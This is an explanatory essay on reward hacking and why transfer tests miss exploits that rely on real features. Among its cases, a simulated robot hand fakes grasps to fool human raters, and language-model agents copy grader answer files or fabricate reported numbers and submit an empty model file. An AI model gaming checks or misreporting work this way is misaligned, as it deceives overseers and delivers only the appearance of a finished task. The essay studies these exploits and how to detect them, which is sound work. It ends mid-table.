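# AI exploits that rely on real weaknesses, and why brittleness tests miss them

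## Two kinds of exploit and the claim about them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that has earned more reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes is called its policy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

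Designers often cannot reward the thing they want. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it to the surface. Agents manage this so rarely that a reward for it alone would give them nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which goes up with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want during training. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

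That behaviour is an exploit, meaning a strategy that earns a high score by a route the designers did not intend and would reject if they understood it. Researchers also call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework to get the mark. A surprising strategy is not necessarily an exploit. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a highly unconventional move that delighted its designers because it helped win the game, as they had intended.

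A system's score may come from an evaluator, a person, group or other AI model whose judgement decides the score. It may also come from a harness, the software that presents a task to the system, runs its actions and scores the result. Harnesses have gaps too. Dharna and colleagues include an account of agents that were supposed to learn to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents instead learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them, and the reward went up.

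### What it means to game a reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

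In words, a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Small changes in the true values can also determine whether a proxy is safe. A proxy that values every room at 1 is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It fails if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen (2 to 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5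 to 3).

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose among all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This leaves little room for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward and still safe. The proof is short if policies may depend on the past. Suppose neither reward is constant and the two never conflict, meaning that no policy beats another on one reward and loses to it on the other. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and let a weighted coin decide at the start which of them to run. As the probability of running the best policy rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's score on each reward passes through every value from the lowest to the highest. So any other policy matches the mixture at some probability $\alpha$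 on the true reward and at some probability $\beta$ on the proxy. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which is a conflict. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict. It depends on whether a bad switch exists anywhere, and training may never come across it. With a finite list of policies, some non-trivial safe pairs always exist. But training often does find bad switches. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hand-made proxies, where optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In a typical pattern, both rewards rise together for a while, then the true one collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

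The definition does not depend on how a policy raises its proxy reward, so exploiting a simulator glitch and fooling a gullible judge can produce the same pair of numbers. An affordance is something that the surroundings let an agent do. To tell the two exploits apart, one has to identify the affordance behind each and check where else it exists.

### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The playing area, built in the physics simulator MuJoCo, held one to three agents on each team, fixed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place. Seekers received 1 point whenever a hider was in view and lost 1 when all the hiders were out of sight, and the hiders received the opposite. Agents received no points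 for touching the boxes. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

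The ride works because agents in the simulation move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. If an agent stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves with the agent. A person on a crate cannot do this, because they can push only against the crate, which pushes back just as hard. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, although small teams often ran out of time.

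Surfing is not clearly an exploit. Baker and colleagues count it among the six strategies that the training produced, and they were evidently pleased with the sequence. But in their discussion they also list it as a case of agents "exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" and call for ways to build environments without such unwanted behaviour. The reward was sound, since the surfing seekers really did find the hiders. Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking by whether the designers would have to repair the reward or the environment, and they put surfing in the environment group, though they grant that the boundary is fuzzy. Surfing fits the definition that Skalse and colleagues use only if the true reward includes an unwritten condition that agents move only as bodies can.

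Surfing relies on an agent's ability to push itself along without a foothold. Agents can do this in this simulation and in any other that uses the same movement rule, but not in a real room with real boxes. Surfing is therefore an artifact exploit, meaning one that relies on something found only in the simulator, a learned model or the test software.

The natural check for an artifact exploit is a transfer test: running the strategy in a changed or real setting and measuring how far its score falls. If the surfing policy were run on wheeled robots, the seeker on top of the box should go nowhere. Baker and colleagues worked only in simulation, so this is a prediction from mechanics, though a fairly safe one. A fall in score, when treated as evidence of an exploit, is a brittleness signal. It needs careful interpretation, because legitimate strategies also tend to do worse outside the simulator,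 where motors lag and floors are uneven. Roboticists call the difference between performance in simulation and in the real world the reality gap.

### A hand in front of the camera

Software can work out whether a seeker sees a hider. For many other tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people supply the judgement instead. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment of behaviour a value $\hat r$ that accounts for these choices, on the assumption that the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

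$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}},$$

where each sum runs over one clip. Equal totals give even odds, and a lead of one point gives odds of about 73%. The agent then trains on the predicted reward, while people go on comparing fresh clips of whatever it is now doing. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

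The second case comes from the same project and appears in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people comparing clips took this for a grasp, so training did not push the robot to learn the harder skill. The post describes the case in one sentence and a short animation, and doesn't report how often the trick worked or how many people it fooled. It is good evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't show how common it is.

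Sources disagree about who was fooled. OpenAI writes that the robot's policy tricked the evaluators; Skalse and colleagues, citing the same post, write that it tricked the reward model. The difference matters because a learned reward model can make errors that the evaluators don't share. Christiano and colleagues saw this in an experiment in which a program with access to the game's true score replaced the human raters and made all its comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless volleys. This is an artifact exploit of the reward model, and fresh comparisons fix it because a person who sees the endless volley can mark it down. They would not have helped with the robot hand, because people would have seen a grasp in each new clip and approved it, reinforcing the reward model's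 mistake.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but the error about the hand was the same every time. It was a blind spot, a kind of error that an evaluator regularly fails to notice, and a method that learns from choices alone cannot distinguish a blind spot from a preference. The instructions to raters in the paper's robotics experiments, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," would not have protected them either, because someone who saw the hand close in front of the object would have believed that they had witnessed a grasp. Catching the error requires the ground truth, meaning whether the task was in fact done, as established independently of the evaluator being influenced. For a grasp, this is easy to establish by lifting the hand and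 seeing whether the object comes up with it.

The trick relies on a person judging depth from a single flat picture. The robot was simulated, but a real metal hand in front of a real camera would block the view in the same way, and the person would have the same difficulty judging depth. This makes it a real-affordance exploit, one that relies on a feature of the world that is also present where the system is used. Such an exploit can still stop working if people respond to it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to help the raters judge depth, and reported that this dealt with the problem. The lines are a small example of adaptation, a change in people, rules or markets that is made in response to an exploit and weakens it.

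### The claim in four steps

Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large systems behind today's chatbots, have not put an end to reward hacking. On their account the exploits have moved from the quirks of particular test environments toward descriptions and social expectations, which is closer to the hand than to the boxes. If so, it matters a good deal whether transfer tests can catch an exploit like the hand. There is a simple argument that they cannot:

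1. Every exploit relies on some feature of the setting in which it earns its score.
2. A transfer test reveals an exploit only if it removes that feature.
3. Some features, such as human credulity, are present in every realistic setting.
4. So a transfer test from one realistic setting to another is silent about exploits that use those features.

Every exploit relies on some feature of its setting, almost by definition. A strategy scores well because its setting responds to it in a certain way, and "feature" is broad enough to cover whatever produces that response, whether a line of simulator code or a rater's eyesight.

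The condition on transfer tests follows from the meaning of "relies on", provided that the list of features the exploit needs is complete. If an exploit needs only two features, and both are present in the new setting, then it works there too and the score stays high. The hand's exploit needs a person who misjudges depth, but it may also need one camera angle, objects of about one size, or the way a particular simulator moves a wrist. If any of these changes, the score might fall even though the person is as easy to fool as before. Whether a given exploit has such further needs is an empirical question that the argument alone doesn't settle.

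The statement about credulity is entirely empirical, and it could be false in several ways. People who encounter the deployed system may have different blind spots from the people who rated it in training, or they may have a second camera. They may also be fooled at first and then learn. Evidence for the statement would be an exploit that keeps its score with new evaluators, on new tasks and after people have had time to react.

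The conclusion also follows logically from the rest of the argument. It concerns only the brittleness signal. The score does not fall, so the test gives no warning. A hand that truly grasps the object would also keep its score, so the tester cannot tell from a strategy's success in the new setting whether the hand is truly grasping.

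## How a transfer test exposes exploits of simulators and test software

A transfer test starts from a strategy that already scores well. The tester freezes it, so that it learns nothing more, and runs it many times in the setting where it was trained and many times in a changed one, with the same scoring in both. The brittleness signal is the difference between the two averages:

$$B(\pi) = S_{\text{training}}(\pi) - S_{\text{changed}}(\pi).$$

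A large positive $B$ shows that the strategy relied on something the tester changed, but not what that was or whether relying on it was wrong. Honest strategies also do somewhat worse after the change, so the tester needs to run one through the same change for comparison.

A transfer test outside AI exposed cheating in Volkswagen's diesel cars. US regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where each car stood on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. The two Volkswagens met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, stayed at or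 below the limit on most of its routes, so ordinary driving could not explain the gap. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the laboratory test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The road test exposed the cheat because the cues it relied on were missing. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a trained agent finds its exploits by trial and error, but a transfer test works the same way on both.

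### Making the unreal parts unreliable

Testing a robot after training can be slow and can break the machine. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed making the changes during training instead. Jakobi used artificial evolution, in which a program generates many controllers (here, small neural networks that steer a robot), scores each one in simulation, and breeds new ones from the best.

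Jakobi began from the fact that no simulation copies the whole world. The designer chooses which interactions between the robot and its surroundings to model. Jakobi calls these interactions the base set, and the parts of the simulation that correspond to them base set aspects. A simulation cannot run with gaps, so the designer fills in the rest with arbitrary values and processes. These are implementation aspects, and nothing in reality corresponds to them. Suppose a real sensor, pointed in a certain direction, returns some value between 0 and 13. The range is a base set aspect. The simulation still has to return a particular number, and if it always returns 7, the 7 is an implementation aspect that a controller may come to depend on.

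Jakobi argued that a controller will work on the real robot if it relies only on base set aspects ("base set exclusive") and tolerates the errors in how the simulation models them ("base set robust").

To obtain the first property, the program randomly chooses new values for every implementation aspect before each trial and scores a controller on its average over several trials. Suppose one controller scores 100 when the sensor returns 7 and 0 otherwise, while another scores 80 using only the fact that the value lies between 0 and 13. The first wins if the sensor always returns 7, but if that happens in only one trial out of four, the first averages 25 and the second still scores 80, so evolution keeps the second. The program only has to make the unreal parts unreliable enough that controllers score best by ignoring them, so it doesn't have to show controllers every possible case.

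The changes must come between trials, and noise within each trial is no substitute, because controllers can rely on noise that is present in every trial. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and two colleagues simulated more noise than the real robot experienced. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise, and these scored well in simulation but failed badly on the robot. For the second property, Jakobi also varied the base set aspects from trial to trial, but only by about as much as he thought the model might be wrong.

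Jakobi tried the method on two robots. One was the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive up a corridor, pass a lamp on its left or right, and turn at a T-junction toward the side the lamp had been on. Jakobi's simulation ran to about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. Once the simulated robot had gone far enough, the program turned it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor. The robot then had a solid wall behind it, where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi treated that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, so the sensors facing it returned high values in some trials and low or random values in others. The program also changed the starting angle, corridor length and corridor width for each trial, with widths between 13 and 23 centimetres. One evolved controller then turned the correct way in all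 60 of its runs in real mazes, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training.

The second robot carried a camera around a black-walled arena and had to approach a white paper triangle while avoiding a white square. Lamps above the arena flashed on and off at different rates. An earlier team had evolved controllers for this task entirely on the real robot, but those controllers were about 80% reliable under constant lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulation contained very little about vision. A camera pixel pointed at the black wall returned a brightness between 0 and 13, and one pointed at either shape returned 14 or 15. For each trial, the program chose one of three ways to generate the numbers within those ranges. Pixels pointed at the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0 to 15, so controllers could not rely on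 them. Under the flashing lamps, the controller evolved in this simulation reached the triangle in 98 of 100 real trials when the triangle was on the right and in 97 of 100 when it was on the left.

Jakobi claims only "some evidence" for his hypothesis, which seems right, since he reports real-world trials of one evolved controller per robot and no comparison run in which the implementation aspects stayed fixed. The variation also made evolution harder: repeated runs with the network design from the earlier camera work produced no reliable controller, and he had to replace the design. The designer also has to know which parts of the simulation are unreal, which Jakobi calls the hardest part of the job because many of them are unintended by-products of the modelling.

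The method in *The Transferability Approach* (2013) needs no such list. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux suspected that the controllers with the best scores in simulation often exploit badly modelled physics. Their program therefore measures a controller's fitness in the simulator and its disparity, which is how far its behaviour in simulation departs from its behaviour on the real robot. It keeps the controllers that no other controller beats on both measures. Measuring every disparity would take too many real trials, so the program measures a few and estimates the rest from them. With a small wheeled robot in a maze and a four-legged walking robot, about ten experiments on the real machine were enough to find controllers that were effective and transferable.

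Both methods select for strategies that rely on real things, whether or not the designer approves. If Jakobi had put a gullible human judge into his base set, on the grounds that real judges are gullible, a controller that fooled the judge would have passed repeated trials and had low disparity.

### The agent that put out fireballs

A designer can at least try to list the unreal parts of a simulation written by hand, but this is much harder if the simulation is a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a network that had learned to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to avoid them. It earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play. An average above 750 over 100 rounds counts as solving the task.

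Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent was about to die, from the current numbers, the agent's action and a memory of earlier steps. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, entirely on a simulated game made from these predictions.

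In early runs the agent found a way to move that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rounds. If a fireball began to form, the agent put it out by moving in a particular way. No movement has this effect in Doom. The prediction network had learned from random play, and the agent had steered it into situations unlike any in its training data, where its predictions were wrong. The controller could find such errors more easily because it received the network's internal memory as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

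To make the trick harder, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted a setting called the temperature, written $\tau$. The second network assigns probabilities to many possible next moments, and the temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely one. At a high temperature, fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and ran each for 100 rounds in the real game. The figures after ± are spreads, and the last column is the score in the model minus the real score.

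| Temperature $\tau$ | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Fall $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 | not applicable |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model and about as badly as random play in the real game. The largest fall in the table, in the top row, comes from a simulation in which the agent needed no exploit. Firing and holding fire are separate possibilities in the network's predictions, and at a temperature of 0.1 the program never picks the one in which a fireball appears. The monsters therefore don't shoot, whatever the agent does, so the agent never learned to dodge. $B$ alone would not have distinguished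 this case from the fireball trick.

At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model because the real game was easier. This result is in slight tension with Jakobi's warning about constant noise, since the temperature was the same in every trial. A likely explanation is that putting out a fireball takes precise control over the network's next prediction, and random sampling disrupts that control. The agent could still have come to depend on the noise itself, as Jakobi's controllers once did, but a score that rises on transfer would not reveal this.

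The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), also reports the score of 1,092. This is the best of five scores, and only runs in the real game could show which temperature was best. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore used the transfer test to help obtain a good agent, as well as to check it afterwards.

### How far imperfect models can be trusted

Ha and Schmidhuber expected agents to exploit their model because the model was only approximate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this expectation into a theorem. The definition copies the one that Skalse and colleagues gave for rewards, except that the reward stays fixed and the world changes. Let $\mathcal{T}$ stand for the true transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and let $\mathcal{T}'$ be the model in which the agent trains. The two are exploitable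 if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

So $\pi$ is better in reality, and the model recommends $\pi'$.

The main result is that such a pair of policies nearly always exists. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities smoothly, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Each policy has one value in reality and another in the model, and each value has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises its value in the model and lowers its value in reality, and the policies before and after the change are the pair in the definition. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings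 are the same. The result still holds when the agent is restricted to policies that are close to the best possible. When the agent has only a finite list of policies, some non-trivial pair of reward functions is always safe, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a counterexample to the same claim for transition models.

This definition concerns the order of two policies, whereas $B$ concerns the score of one. A model that overestimates every policy's score by the same amount produces a large $B$ and no reversal. The Doom model at its lowest temperature comes close to this, because every policy survives if no monster fires, and the definition requires the model to rank a worse policy above a better one. A model can also predict scores quite accurately and still put two good policies in the wrong order, so a small $B$ does not prove that the agent chose well.

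Many reversals will be too small to matter. The theorem has a second part for people who can tolerate reversals up to some size $\varepsilon$, where the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, taken over every state and action. Reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides are impossible as long as the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count in its decisions, is no longer than

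$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of one percentage point ($\delta = 0.01$), the safe horizon is 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps needs $\delta = 0.0001$, so planning about ten times as far takes a model a hundred times as accurate. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a given model may do far better. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover networks like the Doom model, whose states are continuous. Still, it suggests that we should expect artifact exploits in long tasks, and that a high score inside a learned model is weak evidence that a policy works until the policy has run somewhere else.

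### Hardened and rewritten tests for language models

When researchers test a language-model agent, which works by issuing commands on a computer, the test software, or harness, takes the place of the simulator. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek office-like tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found the grader's metadata file, which contained the answers, and copied them. This took two commands, while doing the task honestly takes about eight. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the script that would check its work and saw that it only checked for three numbers in a report and for a model file, so it made up the numbers and submitted an empty model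 file.

Thaman then hardened the harness in four ways: moving the metadata out of the agent's reach, running the grader outside the agent's workspace with strict rules for reading answers, randomly changing file names or codes between jobs, and recomputing intermediate steps to check that the agent had carried them out. In the original harness, 6.5% of runs contained an exploit. Each measure alone reduced the rate to between 3.8% and 5.2%, and all four together reduced it to 0.8%. Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance variation.

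These figures are encouraging for test designers, but they also show a weakness of the brittleness signal. Measured by success, $B$ is 0.4 percentage points, so someone comparing only the two success rates would have concluded that there were no exploits to find. Even if every exploit had been the agent's only way to succeed, the success rate could have fallen by no more than 6.5 points. Thaman found the exploits by applying fixed rules to the harness's records of every command the agent ran and every file it opened. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms.

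The success rate held up because the agents changed what they did. With the metadata gone, o3 searched the log and found the right records. The Doom controller could not adapt, because it had only one way of behaving, which failed in the real game. A language-model agent chooses its strategy again on each run, so a test that changes the setting and reruns the agent may be comparing two different strategies. To use $B$ to assess a particular exploit, the tester has to hold that exploit fixed, for example by replaying the same commands in the hardened harness.

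*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes isomorphic perturbation testing, a method that does hold the answer fixed. In its puzzles, a model sees facts about several trains and has to write a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the others. A real rule might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, such as train 0. A checker that tests the answer only on the given trains accepts both. The method therefore checks the same answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train has a new name but every car keeps its colour and length. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it names trains that aren't in the copy.

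The two puzzles are logically identical, so a general rule scores the same on both. This makes the result much easier to interpret than a robot's lower score on a new floor. However, the method detects only dependence on names. An answer that described each eastbound train by the exact colours and lengths of its cars would also be a list rather than a general rule, but it would still pass after the renaming.

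Thaman also wrote harder versions of each job, with more data and tighter limits, but kept every opportunity for an exploit. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though increases this small could be chance. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted an answer file and a programming bug in three puzzle games. As the puzzles got harder, most of the models they tested used the planted flaws more often. In Thaman's jobs, an honest solution took a median of 12 commands in the standard versions and 23 in the hard ones, while an accessible answer file can still be copied just as quickly.

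## Evolved circuits that used real physics and still broke

The fireball trick and the copied answer files stopped working once someone changed a piece of software. Strategies that rely on nothing artificial can also break, as experiments with evolved electronic circuits showed. In these experiments, a program proposed a circuit, loaded it onto real hardware and scored what the hardware did, so there was no simulated physics to exploit. Many of the circuits still failed when something in the room changed.

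### A tone detector without a clock

Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, worked with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small units called cells. The chip's memory determines what each cell does and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which 1,800 bits of memory fully specified.

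The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the incoming waves would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any other components outside the chip. The 100 cells each respond within a few nanoseconds, and together they had to time waves that last roughly 100,000 times longer.

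The program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second tones at each of two frequencies in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the frequencies. It then bred a new generation from the better circuits. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

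To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick a cell at random, fix its output at 0 or 1, and leave it fixed if the score did not fall. The program repeated this until only 32 cells were left that it could not fix without lowering the score. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them, near the bottom right, made the circuit perform much worse, even though that cell's own result was not sent to any other cell. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. They lie on or beside the path of signals whose exact timing matters, so a tiny change in delay is enough to disturb the output.

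The timing also came from the physics of the chip. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute it to a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small electric charges in wires and transistors. Chip designers normally follow rules that keep such effects from mattering. Thompson deliberately left these rules out because he wanted evolution to be free to use any physical property of the silicon. Since his circuit does the intended job in a way he chose to allow, it is a useful example of an honest strategy that depends on unusual features, rather than an exploit.

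During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each of these temperatures, the output for one of the tones briefly flickered to the wrong voltage. Resistance, capacitance and delay all vary with temperature, and the circuit had no other way to measure time, so the boundary between "low tone" and "high tone" moved. At the usual temperature, the output was steady for anything above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, which left some margin, but the shift in both tests exceeded it.

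Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, the circuit that had scored best in the new position did worse, but a different one worked perfectly.

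These falls are smaller than the story's reputation suggests. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, a popular account from Christ's College, Cambridge, says that the evolved program "wasn't effective" on another chip. The circuit did perform worse in later tests on a second chip of the same model, but "wasn't effective" suggests a complete failure, which no one would expect from a 7% fall within one chip.

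Some evolved circuits do fail completely, though. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated this style of experiment on a current FPGA. They evolved an oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats at a set frequency, and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to zero. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the chip produced its usual output only after several minutes, as it approached its normal temperature.

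Whitley and colleagues also tested a conventional design, which a transfer test needs for comparison. They built an oscillator by hand, connecting the cells in a loop, and ran it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so the chips differ, but not enough to stop a simple circuit from oscillating. They put only one evolved oscillator through the transfer test, and its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz even on its own chip, so the experiment doesn't show how often evolved circuits fail this badly.

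### An oscillator that was a radio

Layzell had also tried to evolve 25 kHz oscillators, and Bird and Layzell describe the results. He used a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, and Layzell wanted to see whether an oscillator could evolve without one.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, no circuit earned enough for evolution to build on, so he decided to reward a strong output signal as well, even if the signal was just noise. For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was

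$$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\Bigr).$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the signal, $f$ is its average frequency, $k$ is a constant, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The term in brackets is largest when the circuit hits the target. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, since it equals 1 only if all 20 readings agree. A circuit at or below 60 Hz earned only $a$, so that it could not gain credit by picking up the hum of the mains supply.

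Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms let the circuit respond to very faint signals. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close to the board.

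This was possible because the program observed each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, taking 20 readings 100 microseconds apart. A signal that wandered between 24.5 and 25.5 kHz during that time, but averaged 25 kHz, would have earned 96% of the maximum for frequency, regardless of what it did afterwards. A borrowed signal also scored the same as one the circuit had generated. Measuring for longer would have exposed the fluctuations without moving the board or changing its surroundings.

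The radio is an exploit because Layzell wanted an oscillator and would have rejected a receiver. It used real radio waves, copper and transistors, and it depended on particular computers being switched on nearby. Bird and Layzell don't report switching the computers off, but without their radio waves the circuit would have had no signal to amplify.

Circuits that did oscillate could be just as dependent on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. After the program reloaded them, they worked again whether the iron was on or off, but they failed if the program set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the original order left behind electric charge that the circuits needed. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground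 and stopped working when it was unplugged. Swapping a typical oscillator's transistors for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

Bird and Layzell compare these circuits to organisms that live in nearly constant conditions. Such organisms can become efficient specialists, while general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings change a lot. The laboratory changed very little during each experiment, so depending on the soldering iron did not put a circuit at a disadvantage.

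### Real features and common features

A strategy that uses only real things can still fail in some places, because the feature it relies on can exist outside the simulator, learned model or test software without being common and stable. A feature is common and stable if it is present in most of the places where the system will be used, for as long as the system is used there. Whether a feature is real and whether it is common and stable are independent questions, so there are four combinations.

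| Feature the strategy relies on | Real? | Common and stable? | Where the strategy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names of the trains in one copy of a logic puzzle | No | No | Only in copies with the same names |
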